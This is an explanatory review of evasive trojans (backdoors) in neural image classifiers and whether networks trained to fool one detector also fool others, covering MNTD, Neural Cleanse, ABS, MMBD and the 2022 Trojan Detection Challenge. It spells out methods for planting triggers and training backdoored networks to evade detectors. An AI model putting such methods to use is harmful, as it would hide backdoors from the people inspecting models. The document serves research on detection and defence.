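# Evasive trojans and whether they fool detectors they were not trained against

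## What is a trojaned network, and how is a whole model checked for one?

A trojan is hidden behaviour that someone has planted in a neural network. The network works normally unless an input contains a secret pattern, called the trigger, which makes it give an output the attacker chose in advance. Many papers call this a "backdoor". An evasive trojan is one whose maker also trained the network to resemble a clean one, so that it would pass an inspection before use. Researchers have written several programs, called detectors, for these inspections, and an attacker can train against any detector they can run. It is harder to say whether the trojan will also evade detectors the attacker never had. That depends a good deal on what each detector measures and on whether the attacker or the defender was the last to adapt.

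Most of the research concerns image classifiers, networks that assign a picture to one of a fixed list of classes. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) gave an early demonstration on MNIST, a standard collection of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. They copied some of the training images, added a bright pixel or a small bright pattern to the bottom right corner, and put the copies in the training set with false labels. The trained network classified ordinary digits correctly and misclassified the marked ones as planned. In a second experiment, they trained a street-sign detector to label a stop sign as a speed-limit sign whenever it carried a yellow square. They then stuck a Post-it note on a real stop sign near their office, and the network labelled a photograph of it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

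The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs that the network assigns to the target label, which is the class the attacker wants. Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary inputs that it classifies correctly. An attacker needs both to be high. Gu and his co-authors attacked MNIST networks so that a trigger turned one chosen digit into another. The error rate on clean images was at most 0.17% higher than an honestly trained network's, and at most 0.09% of triggered images failed to get the target label. Testing such a network on ordinary digits would therefore not reveal the attack.

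Trojans also vary in how specific they are. A highly specific trojan is set off only by its intended trigger, not by similar patterns. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, measured an early version of this as the success rate "with a wrong key", which they wanted to be zero so that strangers would not find the trojan by chance. Specificity also affects detection, because a trojan that responds to many patterns is easier to find by searching.

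### Kinds of trigger and kinds of target

A patch trigger replaces a small part of the image, like the Post-it note. A blended trigger is a faint overlay on the whole image. Chen and his co-authors introduced the blended kind. They compute the triggered image as α·k + (1 − α)·x, where x is the original image, k is the pattern, and the blend ratio α lies between 0 and 1. With α at 0.2, every pixel is one fifth pattern and four fifths original image. Their patterns were a Hello Kitty cartoon and a field of random noise. A higher ratio made the trigger more visible and more reliable. They found that adding 115 blended images to a training set of about 600,000 face photographs could be enough for a success rate above 80%.

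Attacks also differ in the labels they target. In an all-to-one attack, every triggered input is meant to get the same target label. In an all-to-all attack, each class has its own target label. Gu and his co-authors trained a network to label each triggered digit as the next digit, and it did so for more than 99% of the triggered images. The success rate of an all-to-all attack is therefore the share of triggered inputs that get the label assigned to their class. *NNoculation* (2020) covers both kinds of attack, along with rarer designs such as a trojan that activates only when several triggers appear together. Much of the evidence on evasive trojans concerns all-to-one attacks, including the evidence from the 2022 Trojan Detection Challenge, a competition whose entrants built trojans and tried to detect them.

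### What the attacker controls and what the defender has

The usual setting is a supply chain. Training a large network is expensive, so a user may pay someone else to do it or download a finished network. Gu et al. describe a user who specifies the architecture, receives a set of weights, and accepts them if the network reaches a required accuracy on images the user has held back. The supplier controls everything between the specification and the weights. A malicious supplier can doctor the training data, change the training procedure, or edit the finished weights directly, as Hong, Carlini and Kurakin did in *Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*.

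That control makes most evasive trojans possible. A supplier can add a second goal to the training, such as making the model look clean to a particular detector. The attacker Chen and his co-authors imagined could not do this, because he could only slip a few images into somebody else's training set.

The defender has the model's weights and some clean data but doesn't know the trigger or the target label. The amount of clean data allowed is a matter of convention. Some detectors need only one image per class, while the Trojan Detection Challenge set no limit because, according to its *FAQ*, such limits were neither very relevant nor realistic.

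A defender could look for a trojan in the training data, the inputs or the model itself. Dataset-level detection examines the training data for doctored examples, which doesn't help if the supplier keeps the data or inserted the trojan by editing the weights. Input-level detection screens each input as it arrives, so it has to run for as long as the network is in use. One such method, STRIP, disturbs the input strongly and checks whether the classification changes, since a trigger tends to keep controlling the classification under disturbances that would change it for an ordinary image. Model-level detection gives one verdict on the whole network before anyone deploys it, and *The Trojan Detection Challenge* (Mazeika, Hendrycks and colleagues, 2023) defines it by the defender's lack of any triggered input. Evasive trojans are meant to defeat this kind of detection. Some model-level detectors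 examine only the weights, without running the network. The three that this literature usually tests trojans against, MNTD, Neural Cleanse and ABS, all run it, and the challenge's organisers chose them as baselines because each takes a distinct approach.

### How to score a detector

A model-level detector usually gives each network a suspicion score, and researchers summarise its performance with AUROC (AUC in some papers), the chance that a randomly chosen trojaned network scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. Suppose three trojaned networks score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and three clean ones score 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2. This gives nine pairs of one trojaned and one clean network. The trojaned network with a score of 0.9 scores higher than all three clean ones, and the other two trojaned networks each score higher than two. The trojaned network therefore has the higher score in seven of the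 nine pairs, so the AUROC is 78%. A perfect detector reaches 100%, and guessing gives 50%.

Reversing the detector's scores, so that networks that scored high now score low, changes its AUROC from 78% to 22%. The detector has lost no information, and a defender who noticed the reversal could flip the scores back and recover the 78%. An attacker who pushes a detector's score as low as possible may therefore produce trojaned networks that stand out because they look cleaner than clean ones. The attacker's ideal AUROC is 50%, since at 10% a defender could reverse the scores and reach 90%. To discover which way the scores run, though, the defender needs some networks already known to be clean or trojaned.

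Published tables sometimes don't show whether a detector performed at chance or was consistently wrong. *Detecting AI Trojans Using Meta Neural Analysis* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2019), for example, lists several detectors only as "≤50%". Even an AUROC of exactly 50% doesn't prove that the scores are useless. If every trojaned network scored 0.5 while half the clean ones scored 0.9 and the other half 0.1, the AUROC would be 50%, but the scores would still separate the two groups. AUROC also measures only the ranking, so a defender checking a single network still has to decide what score is too high.

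### MNTD

Xu and his co-authors proposed Meta Neural Trojan Detection (MNTD), which treats detection as an ordinary classification problem where each example is a network. The classifier, called a meta-classifier, needs many example networks to learn from.

The defender first trains these examples, called shadow networks, on a small clean dataset. Xu and his co-authors trained 2,048 clean and 2,048 trojaned ones on a dataset one-fiftieth the size of the original training set. Shadow networks can be much less accurate than the networks being inspected. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, the clean shadow networks reached 39% accuracy, compared with 61% for the inspected networks.

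Since the defender does not know what trojan to expect, each trojaned shadow gets one drawn at random from a broad range that the paper calls the jumbo distribution. The draw settles the trigger's position, size, pattern and transparency, along with the target label and the share of doctored training images. A single formula covers both patches and overlays:

x′ = (1 − m)·x + m·((1 − α)·t + α·x)

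Here t is the pattern and m is a mask, equal to 1 where the trigger applies and 0 elsewhere. A small mask with α at 0 gives a solid patch. A mask of 1 everywhere gives a blended trigger. (In this formula α stands for transparency, so a high value means a faint trigger, the opposite of the blend ratio above.)

The defender then needs to turn each network into a list of numbers. MNTD feeds the network ten query inputs and joins the ten sets of outputs into one list, which has 100 numbers for a ten-class network. A small two-layer classifier takes this list and returns a suspicion score. The queries begin as random noise, and training adjusts them together with the classifier to separate clean shadow networks from trojaned ones as well as possible. The resulting queries need not look like images. *Universal Litmus Patterns* (Kolouri, Saha and colleagues, 2020) describes a detector built on much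 the same idea.

After roughly 14 hours of preparation, MNTD can inspect a new network in a few milliseconds, using only the network's outputs. Xu and his co-authors tested it on nine combinations of attack and dataset, which included speech commands, electricity records and film reviews as well as images. They measured an average AUROC above 97%, with a low of 89%. MNTD also scored between 98% and 100% on all-to-all trojans, although all the trojaned shadow networks it learned from had single-target trojans. This is impressive generalisation, but the makers of the trojans in these tests had not tried to hide them. The meta-classifier has learned whatever difference separated the trojaned shadow networks from the clean ones, and a trojan may not need that difference to work.

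### Neural Cleanse

Neural Cleanse requires no example networks. It relies on the idea, which Wang, Yao and colleagues describe in *Neural Cleanse*, that a trojan creates a shortcut to its target label. Getting a classifier to label every image of a cat, a ship or a frog "airplane" normally takes a large change to each image. If the network carries a trojan with airplane as its target label, a small sticker is enough. So for each class, the defender searches for the smallest pattern that sends all inputs to that class, and suspects a trojan if one class needs a much smaller pattern than the others. This search is called trigger inversion.

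The search adjusts a pattern and a mask together to minimise the sum of two terms. The first is the classification error, measured as if the candidate class were the correct answer for every image. The second is the total size of the mask, multiplied by a weight. Wang and his co-authors tuned that weight during the search so that the pattern still redirected more than 99% of the clean images to the candidate class.

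An outlier test then compares the sizes. In a made-up network with five classes, suppose the smallest patterns cover 15, 60, 70, 75 and 80 pixels. The median is 70. The distances from it are 55, 10, 0, 5 and 10, and their median is 10. Multiplying that by 1.4826, the usual correction for normally distributed data, gives 14.8. Each class's index is its distance from the median size divided by this figure, so the first class has an index of 55 / 14.8, or 3.7. Neural Cleanse flags any class whose pattern is smaller than the median and whose index is above 2, so it would report this network as trojaned and name the first class as the target label. In the original paper, the index was above 3 for all six trojaned networks and below 2 for their clean counterparts.

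Later work found weaknesses in Neural Cleanse. Tao, Shen and colleagues, in *Better Trigger Inversion Optimization in Backdoor Scanning*, trace one to the multiplication of mask by pattern, which gives the search many places to get stuck before it reaches the smallest trigger. The search can also return a harmless feature instead of a trigger. Liu, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *ABS*, planted a yellow rectangle as the trigger for "airplane", and in 40% of runs Neural Cleanse returned a shape that probably represented a wing. In their tests on one type of network, Neural Cleanse found every trojan whose trigger covered up to 4% of the image and none whose trigger covered more than 6%. The method's premise fails for all-to-all trojans, since no class attracts every input, and Xu and his co-authors measured 51% and 52% on them.

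Their other results for Neural Cleanse are less predictable. On MNIST it scored 92% against patches and 90% against blended triggers, which it should have missed because they cover the whole image. On CIFAR-10 it scored only 54% against patches. A likely reason for the 90% is that the search need not find the real trigger, only a small pattern that activates the same trojan. A more specific trojan would have fewer such patterns. In two of the networks that Wang and his co-authors examined, the pattern they recovered was at least ten times smaller than the attacker's trigger.

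The method is still used despite its faults. Most later trigger-inversion scanners build on it, according to Tao and his co-authors, and *Poison-then-Hide* (2026), a paper on trojans in pretrained image encoders, uses the method's mask sizes and outlier score as a test.

### ABS

Artificial Brain Stimulation (ABS), devised by Liu et al., feeds a clean image into the network and varies the activation of one internal neuron while holding the rest of its layer fixed. If some level of activation raises one class well above all the others for every image tried, ABS treats the neuron as a suspect. Neurons that represent strong natural features can also behave this way, so ABS then runs trigger inversion on the suspect neuron. It reports a trojan if the resulting pattern makes the network assign the clean images to a single class.

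On 177 trojaned and 144 clean networks, with one image per class, the method detected more than 90% of the trojans in most settings. The paper acknowledges two assumptions, that the trigger works on inputs of any class and that stimulating one neuron is enough to raise the target label. Spreading the trojan over a group of interacting neurons would break the second assumption, and the paper warns that more advanced attacks might do this.

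MNTD measures a network's outputs on learned queries, Neural Cleanse measures the size of the smallest redirecting pattern, and ABS measures the influence of single neurons. A network could look normal by one measure and odd by another, so evading one detector does not necessarily mean evading the others.

### Who moves last

Xu et al. also attacked their own detector, and the result shows why timing matters. They supposed an attacker who knows everything about a finished MNTD, including its queries and its classifier's parameters. The attacker adds MNTD's suspicion score to the training loss, so the network learns to keep that score low while it learns its task and its trojan. This always worked, with a negligible drop in accuracy or attack success.

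In a second experiment, the defender instead waits until the attacker has finished, then gives the meta-classifier new random parameters and tunes new queries to suit them. The attacker knows this will happen but doesn't know what the parameters will be, so he practises against a set he draws himself. AUROC against the resulting trojans ranged from 76% to 97% across the same nine settings. The attacker knew the detector's design in both experiments, and the defender's advantage came from choosing the random parameters after the attacker had finished.

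"It evades MNTD" can therefore mean very different things, and the same goes for any other detector. An evasive trojan can face four kinds of test:

| Detector | Did the attacker train against it? | Has the defender trained on the evasive trojans? |
|---|---|---|
| The original one, left unchanged | Yes | No |
| The same design, refitted | Against an earlier version, or not at all | Yes |
| A held-out detector | No | No |
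| A newly built detector | No, it did not exist yet | Usually |

Success against the unchanged detector shows little more than that the attacker's optimisation worked. Refitting is a tougher test, in which the defender retrains a known design on labelled examples of the evasive trojans, as the 2022 challenge did with MNTD for each set of networks that entrants submitted. If the trojans still evade detection, the attacker has removed the differences the design can detect, at least with the number of examples available. The redrawn MNTD of Xu and his co-authors is a test of intermediate difficulty, because the defender changed the detector without training it on any evasive trojans.

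A held-out detector is the proper test of transfer, since the trojans and the detector have not been adapted to each other. The test also needs a control, which is the same detector's score on ordinary trojans in the same kind of network. The drop from that score to the score on evasive trojans measures the attacker's success. For example, Neural Cleanse scored 54% on ordinary CIFAR-10 patch trojans, so a score of 54% on evasive ones would not show that the evasion had worked.

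A defender who builds a new detector acts after the attacker and usually has labelled examples to learn from. If the detector succeeds, the evasive trojans must have left some trace, but a defender with only one suspect network and no examples of the method behind it, as will often be the case in practice, might not have found that trace. Real attackers can also download any published detector and test their network on it before release, so they may have already tested against a detector that an experiment held out.

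## Does a trojan trained against one detector also fool others?

Tan and Shokri (2019), in *Bypassing Backdoor Detection Algorithms in Deep Learning*, doubted that an attack designed to evade one defence would also evade others. One of their attacks targeted a method that removes a trojan by deleting the neurons whose activity differs most between triggered and clean inputs. The attacker scales down the activity of the neurons that carry the trojan, so the method deletes other neurons first. A defence that measures something else would be unaffected, and they wrote that the attack "might not transfer well to other defenses". Five years later, researchers claimed that a stronger attack worked more or less regardless of the detector.

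### Training the trojan and the detector in turn

That attack comes from *Game of Trojans* (Sahabandu, Niu and colleagues, 2024). The attacker keeps a private copy of MNTD and works in rounds. In each round he adjusts a set of trojaned networks so that the current detector scores them as less suspicious, then retrains the detector on their outputs and those of clean networks. The next set of trojans therefore has to evade an improved detector, whereas Xu and colleagues trained their evasive trojans against a fixed one. Twenty rounds, all completed before the attacker releases anything, took 67 hours on MNIST and 78 on CIFAR.

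A single formula covers both sides. The attacker chooses the trojaned network T to make it small, and the detector D is trained to make it large:

min_T max_D  E[log(1 − D(z_T))] + E[log D(z_C)] + E[ℓ_T(x′, y′)] + E[ℓ_T(x, y)]

E is an average. z_T and z_C are the outputs of the trojaned network and a clean network on random inputs, and D(z) is the detector's estimate of the probability that an output z came from a clean network. The last two terms are T's classification errors on triggered images x′ with the target label y′ and on clean images x with their correct labels y.

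Training the detector raises the first two terms, which are highest when D is near 0 for trojaned outputs and near 1 for clean ones. The attacker lowers the first term by pushing D(z_T) towards 1, the third by making the trigger work, and the fourth by keeping the network accurate.

Sahabandu and colleagues prove a proposition about the optimum of this game, which is that the outputs of trojaned and clean networks on random inputs have identical distributions there. Let q_T(z) and q_C(z) be the frequencies with which the two kinds of network produce an output z. For a fixed trojaned network, the best possible detector is

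D*(z) = q_C(z) / (q_C(z) + q_T(z))

If clean networks produce some output three times as often as trojaned ones, for example, the best estimate is 75%. Putting D* back into the first two terms turns them, apart from a constant, into

KL(q_T ‖ m) + KL(q_C ‖ m), where m is the average of q_T and q_C

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. The sum is never negative and is zero only when q_T and q_C are the same. When they are the same, D* is ½ for every output, so the detector does no better than chance. The same argument underlies generative adversarial networks, in which an image generator trains against a classifier that learns to detect generated images.

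Sahabandu, Rajabi and colleagues (2022) had already proved the proposition in *Game of Trojans*, an earlier paper with the same main title, and tested it on a simpler detector. That detector judged one output at a time, whereas MNTD judges a network's answers to ten queries together. The simpler detector ended up giving a probability of 0.5 to both clean and evasive networks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a set of satellite images, as the proposition predicts. On CIFAR-10, though, it also failed to recognise an ordinary trojan, so its failure on the evasive one there is not evidence of evasion. Sahabandu and colleagues suggested in 2022 that a detector tuned to the evasive trojan might be poor at finding others, and left the evasion of a broader class of detectors to future work.

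### The results depend on who moves last

The 2024 experiments used MNTD itself. The table shows its AUROC on ordinary trojans, on evasive trojans that the attacker had adjusted to the latest detector, and on evasive trojans after the detector was trained for one more round. CIFAR-100 is a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes.

| Task and trigger | Ordinary trojan | Evasive, attacker last | Evasive, defender last |
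|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, patch | 99.8% | 0% | 62.3% |
| MNIST, blended | 100% | 0% | 83.1% |
| CIFAR-10, patch | 97.8% | 0% | 88.3% |
| CIFAR-10, blended | 96.6% | 0% | 87.8% |
| CIFAR-100, patch | 98.6% | 0% | 78.1% |
| CIFAR-100, blended | 93.8% | 0% | 86.6% |
| Speech commands, patch | 99.4% | 3.6% | 27.7% |
| Speech commands, blended | 99.9% | 0% | 75.3% |

Sahabandu and colleagues treat a lower AUROC as a better attack, so they count 0% as complete success. The attack does succeed against a defender who flags only high suspicion scores. But at 0%, every evasive network scored lower than every clean one, so a defender who also flagged unusually low scores might have caught them all. An MNTD defender already has clean shadow networks and can use their scores to see what is normal.

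The formula explains this overshoot. Its first term, log(1 − D(z_T)), keeps falling as D(z_T) approaches 1, so the attacker keeps gaining even after his networks score like typical clean ones. A more careful attacker could stop at that score, but the experiments did not include such an attacker.

Refitting the detector restored much of its performance. On CIFAR-10, it scored only about nine points lower on evasive trojans than on ordinary ones, even after 78 hours of work by the attacker. The attack did much better on MNIST patches, where the refitted detector reached only 62%. On speech patches, the detector reached 27.7%, but reversing its scores would give 72%. One round of retraining had probably not yet undone the reversal, so the low figure doesn't show that the attack worked best there.

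The speech attacks also reduced clean accuracy from 83% to about 75%, a large enough drop that a buyer who knew what accuracy to expect could reject the network. On MNIST, the drop was at most 0.1 percentage points.

### Why the theorem and the table differ

If the training had reached the optimum in the proposition, every AUROC for the evasive trojans would be close to 50%, whichever side trained last. Sahabandu and colleagues describe the end of the game as a Nash equilibrium, where neither side can do better by changing only its own strategy. But the networks in the table were not at an equilibrium, since one more round of training raised the detector's AUROC on CIFAR-10 from 0% to 88%.

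One reason is that the proof minimises only the two detector terms. It shows that these terms are smallest when the distributions match, but not that a single network can match clean outputs while also carrying a working trojan and classifying well. Sahabandu and colleagues point out that the detector terms involve random inputs while the error terms involve real images, and that a large network has spare weights. This makes a match plausible, but it remains an assumption because the same weights produce the outputs for both kinds of input.

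The proof also assumes the detector can be any function, and it describes the final optimum rather than the path to it. Actual training alternates between two networks, each taking limited steps. Either network can overshoot, and the other then adapts to the overshoot.

Another gap is that the proposition concerns the output for one random input, while MNTD looks at ten outputs together, for queries it has learned. Suppose that on each of two queries, clean and trojaned networks both answer "cat" half the time and "dog" half the time. If clean networks always give the same answer to both queries and trojaned networks always give different ones, a detector can tell them apart by comparing the two answers, but not from either answer alone. Matching the distributions of single outputs would therefore not be enough to defeat MNTD.

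### A detector with random parts

Xu and colleagues proposed a randomised MNTD that draws new parameters after the attacker has finished, so the defender doesn't need any examples of the evasive trojans. The defender can reuse the compute-intensive shadow networks, and training the original meta-classifier for MNIST took only about two minutes. One random draw can be used for a whole batch of suspect networks, provided the attacker doesn't learn it.

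The randomised detector's scores on evasive trojans should be compared with its own scores on ordinary ones. Evasion lowered its AUROC in all nine settings, by seven points on average. The smallest fall was about one point, on blended speech triggers, and the largest was from 99.5% to 81.9%, on blended MNIST triggers. Xu and colleagues remark that evasion sometimes made trojans easier to detect, but this is true only when the randomised detector's scores on evasive trojans are compared with the original MNTD's scores on ordinary ones. On CIFAR-10 patches, for instance, the randomised detector scored 95% on evasive trojans, which is higher than the original's 92% on ordinary trojans but lower than its own 97%.

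On ordinary blended trojans in CIFAR-10, the randomised detector scored 84%, compared with 95% for the original. The randomised detector also faced a weaker attacker than the one in the 2024 paper, since he had trained his trojans against a single private copy instead of a series of improving ones. On MNIST patches, it scored 89% against his trojans, while the refitted detector scored 62% against the 2024 ones. That suggests the repeated rounds removed more of the evidence, but on blended CIFAR-10 triggers the randomised detector scored lower than the refitted one, at 76% compared with 88%.

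### The claim of carry-over to other detectors

Even if a trojaned network matched a clean one perfectly on random inputs, there would be little reason to expect it to evade Neural Cleanse. A working trojan must still make the network behave differently on triggered images, and Neural Cleanse searches for such inputs. Experiments are therefore needed to tell whether the evasion carries over.

Sahabandu and colleagues also tested their trojans against Neural Cleanse, STRIP and TABOR, which extends Neural Cleanse with more search constraints to reduce false alarms. The scores fell in every case. On MNIST patches, Neural Cleanse's score fell from 87.5% on ordinary trojans to 55.9% on evasive ones, STRIP's from 83.8% to 36.7%, and TABOR's from 83.1% to 57.0%. They conclude that the attack's success is "largely agnostic to the detection mechanism" and expect it to work against future detectors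 too. *POSTER*, a three-page conference version by Sahabandu, Xu and colleagues (2024), reports an AUROC of 0 for all four detectors on the image datasets, but in the full paper only MNTD's scores are at or near 0.

However, the evasive trojans in this test differed from the ordinary ones in two ways: they had gone through the min-max training, and they were all-to-all, while the ordinary trojans had a single target label. The full paper says the attack type was changed because these detectors were not designed for all-to-all attacks. TABOR keeps Neural Cleanse's assumption that a trojan sends every input to one class.

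The change of target could account for the whole fall in Neural Cleanse's score, since it had done no better when Xu and colleagues ran it on ordinary all-to-all trojans. For MNIST patches, the evidence on Neural Cleanse looks like this:

| | Single target label | All-to-all |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 87.5% | 51% |
| Min-max training | Not tested | 55.9% |

The two experiments used different triggers, so the difference between 51% and 55.9% means little. But there is no sign that the min-max training made the trojans harder for Neural Cleanse to find. Only the experiment for the empty cell would test transfer, because it would change the training but keep the target the same.

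Several detector scores on ordinary trojans were also already close to guessing, so they had little room to fall. Neural Cleanse scored only 58.6% on patch trojans in CIFAR-10 and about 57% on both kinds of trigger in CIFAR-100, so its drops to 50% or 52% were small. TABOR's score on blended CIFAR-10 triggers fell only from 67% to 63%.

STRIP is an odd choice for this test because it was designed to inspect inputs. To get one score per network, Xu and colleagues averaged its results over the training images, which a buyer would not normally have, and they warned that comparing it directly with model-level detectors was unfair. STRIP also does poorly on all-to-all trojans that were not trained to evade detection, scoring 63% on MNIST and no better than chance on CIFAR-10. It mixes each input with other images and takes a confident answer as a sign of a trigger. An all-to-all trojan's label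 depends on what the original image showed, which the mixing obscures, so the network does not give a confident answer.

Some of STRIP's later scores were well below 50%, which again indicates that the trojans reversed its predictions more than they became undetectable. On speech patches, its score fell from 75% to 22%, and reversing its predictions would give 78%. The speech results are also uncertain because the 2024 paper gives no attack success rates for its all-to-all networks. Xu and colleagues found that all-to-all trojans did not work on speech commands because their success rate was too low, so some of the speech networks that passed inspection may have contained trojans that barely worked.

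An attacker who doesn't need a single target label can evade MNTD, Neural Cleanse and TABOR by combining two separate attacks. He needs the min-max training to beat MNTD, which detects ordinary all-to-all trojans almost perfectly, and the all-to-all target to beat Neural Cleanse and TABOR. The combination is useful to him, but it isn't evidence that training against MNTD hides a trojan from other detectors.

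### A detector the attacker had not targeted

A better test of transfer uses the second attack that Tan and Shokri designed, the more general one. They added a second network, a discriminator, which tries to tell triggered images from clean ones by the activity in one of the classifier's late layers. The classifier trains to label images as the attacker wants and, at the same time, to make the discriminator fail:

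L(f(x), y) − λ·L_D(D(H(x)), B(x))

The first term is the classification error. H(x) is the hidden activity for image x, B(x) indicates whether x carries the trigger, L_D is the discriminator's error, and λ is the weight the attacker gives to that error. A larger discriminator error makes the expression smaller.

Tan and Shokri tested their evasive trojan against defences that use hidden-layer activity to find doctored training images, then delete them and retrain the network. Two such defences cut the success rate of an ordinary CIFAR-10 trojan to 1.5% and 1.9%, but the evasive trojan still succeeded 97.3% and 96.2% of the time. The attacker had trained against neither defence, but both rely on the same difference in hidden-layer activity between clean and doctored images that training against the discriminator had suppressed.

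MMBD, a more recent model-level detector, searches for an input that gives each class its largest possible lead over the runner-up. Trojaned networks tend to overfit to their triggers, so a trojan's target class often has an unusually large maximum lead. The search uses no triggered images and does not measure hidden-layer activity.

In *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization*, Yang, Miller and Kesidis (2025) applied Tan and Shokri's attack to ten CIFAR-10 networks with patch trojans and ran MMBD five times on each. MMBD caught none of the trojans. An improved version of MMBD both reported a trojan and named the right target label in 40% of the runs.

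For comparison, in the paper's main experiment on ten networks with ordinary patch trojans, MMBD succeeded in 82% of runs and the improved version in 92%. The comparison may not be exact, because Yang and his co-authors followed Tan and Shokri's configuration, which doctored 5% of the training images, whereas the ordinary trojans needed only 0.1%. But heavier doctoring usually makes a trojan easier to detect, so this difference would not explain the fall. Unlike the test of Neural Cleanse, this test kept a single target label throughout.

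These figures are success rates at a fixed threshold, not AUROCs. A rate of 0% means that no trojaned network crossed the threshold, but the scores might still separate trojaned networks from clean ones. Ten networks are also a small sample, even with five runs each.

An ordinary class's lead comes from its own features, such as the wings of an airplane, while the target label's lead also comes from the trigger. A class with very distinctive features can therefore have an equally large lead, which hides the target label. Yang and colleagues' improved version, called class subspace orthogonalization, uses ten clean images per class to learn which hidden features belong to that class, and then penalises the search for using them. In a simplified linear model, completely excluding a class's own features reduces the score of every ordinary class to zero, while the target label's score stays positive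 because of the trigger. The method also reduced false alarms on clean networks from 14% of runs to 4%.

A plausible explanation for the fall from 82% to 0% is that the hidden activity of triggered images came to resemble that of clean images of the target class. The layers after the discriminator's layer receive only this hidden activity, and they must give almost every triggered image the target label, which only a tenth of clean CIFAR-10 images get. Triggered images therefore cannot have the same hidden activity as clean images in general, and the closest they can come is to resemble clean images of the target class. A trigger that works through the target class's own features would add little to that class's lead, so MMBD would detect nothing unusual. Excluding those features would then also remove part of the trigger's effect, which may be why the improved version reversed only part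 of the fall. Yang and colleagues did not test this explanation.

They found a similar pattern with DRUPE, an attack on pretrained image encoders that makes triggered images blend into the distribution of clean ones. MMBD succeeded in 4% of runs and the improved version in 60%. That experiment has no matching result for an ordinary encoder trojan, so it is harder to tell how much of MMBD's failure came from evasion.

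Yang and colleagues also designed an attack against their own method, using overlaid pieces of a dog's face as the trigger for the label "dog", so that the trigger consisted of the target class's own features. The improved detector still succeeded in at least 90% of runs, even when the overlay was strong enough to see easily. But this attacker could only alter the training images. An attacker who controlled the training could add the improved detector's score to the loss. Xu and his co-authors defeated the original MNTD this way. The 2025 paper does not include an attack of this kind.

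## Can a trojan be trained to resemble clean networks in general?

Sahabandu and colleagues trained their trojans against MNTD, and Tan and Shokri trained theirs against a discriminator that examined hidden-layer activity. An attacker could instead train a trojaned network, without using any detector, to resemble clean ones in as many ways as possible. The network should then evade any detector that relies on a difference the attacker has removed. Mazeika, Zou and colleagues developed a method of this kind in *How Hard is Trojan Detection in DNNs?* (2023), and Mazeika and colleagues used it to make most of the trojaned networks in the 2022 Trojan Detection Challenge.

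### Starting from a clean network

An ordinary trojaned network starts from random weights and learns its task and its trojan together. The evasive kind starts as a copy of a finished clean network, which the attacker fine-tunes, meaning that he continues its training with new goals. In outline, he tries to make this sum small:

ℓ(f(x), y) + ℓ(f(x′), t) + [distance(f, f₀) + randomisation + ℓ(f(x″), y)]

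Here f is the network in training, f₀ is the clean network it started from, and ℓ is the classification error. The first term keeps f accurate on clean images x with their correct labels y. The second installs the trojan by teaching f to give triggered images x′ the target label t. Of the three evasion terms in the bracket, one keeps f close to clean networks, one adds randomness, and one makes the trojan specific by teaching f to treat an image with a wrong trigger, x″, as if it had no trigger. None of the three depends on the kind of trigger, and the challenge's organisers used the method with both patches and blended overlays.

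Copying a clean network helps because networks that behave alike can have very different weights. Swapping two neurons in a hidden layer, along with all their connections, changes many weights but no outputs. Separately trained networks differ in this way and in others, so the attacker learns little from the distance between their weights. Each neuron and weight in a copy corresponds to one in the original, at least at the start.

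Fine-tuning can leave traces unrelated to how the trojan works. For example, some networks store a count of the training batches they have processed, and a copy that was trained again may have a different count. In a *Trojan Detection Challenge* forum post, Mazeika (2022) announced a rule against using such loopholes, though entrants could still use anything derived from the trained parameters. The rule made sense for a competition, since an attacker could easily reset a counter. If an attacker starts from a public network, the defender may also have the original, and comparing the two would show that someone had changed the weights, though not why.

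### Why staying close to one network helps

A defender usually doesn't have the starting network, so they compare a suspect network with clean networks in general. The attacker therefore wants the trojaned networks, as a group, to resemble clean ones. Keeping each trojaned network close to its own starting network achieves this by limiting the 1-Wasserstein distance between the two groups, a standard measure of how far apart they are.

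Take n clean networks and n trojaned ones, and measure the same quantity in each. Pair every trojaned network with a different clean one and average the gaps within the pairs. The 1-Wasserstein distance is the smallest average that any pairing can give:

W₁ = min over pairings of (1/n) · Σ |trojaned value − clean value|

Each trojaned network can be paired with the clean network it started from. W₁ is the smallest average distance over all possible pairings, so it cannot exceed the average distance for this one. An attacker who reduces that average therefore lowers an upper bound on W₁.

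Suppose two clean networks have values of 1 and 2, and fine-tuning changes them to 1.6 and 1.5. The networks move by 0.6 and 0.5, so the average distance between each clean network and its fine-tuned version is 0.55. Pairing 1.5 with 1 and 1.6 with 2 instead gives gaps of 0.5 and 0.4, which average 0.45. The true distance between the groups is therefore 0.45, and the attacker's bound is 0.55.

The bound can be much looser than this. For example, if the first network moved from 1 to 2 and the second from 2 to 1, the partners would be 1 apart on average, but the two groups would still be identical. The attacker would be penalising a change that no comparison of the groups on this quantity could reveal. The advantage is that he can train each network separately, without comparing whole collections. The min-max attack on MNTD, by contrast, required retraining a detector on a set of networks in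 every round.

This assumes that the starting networks are a fair sample of the clean networks the defender knows. A trojaned network could stay very close to its starting network and still look odd if the starting network came from unusual data or an unusual training schedule. The assumption held in the challenge's evasive trojans track, where the clean networks given to entrants came from the same distribution as the ones used to score their submissions, but a real-world supplier would have to guess what the buyer considers normal.

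### Close networks can still be distinguishable

If a detector's score changes by at most k when the measured quantity changes by 1, its average scores for trojaned and clean networks can differ by at most k × W₁. With a W₁ of 0.45 and a k of 2, the gap is at most 0.9. A small W₁ therefore limits this gap for any detector whose score changes gradually with the quantity, including detectors that nobody has built yet. This is the main reason to match clean networks in general.

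But a low W₁ does not guarantee an AUROC near 50%, because a detector's score can change abruptly between nearby values. Suppose the clean networks have values of 1, 2 and 3, and the trojaned ones have values of 1.01, 2.01 and 3.01. W₁ is only 0.01, yet a detector that checks the second decimal place separates the groups perfectly. The sum of Kullback–Leibler divergences from Sahabandu and colleagues' game would be at its maximum here, because no value occurs in both groups.

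The clean values in this example are neater than real ones, which vary continuously. A shift of 0.01 in a single measurement would usually be hard to distinguish from the ordinary differences between networks. But a network has a very large number of weights, and small shifts in many of them can add up to a clear signal. *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* (2024) describes a detector that uses only the weights and tests it on networks from the challenge.

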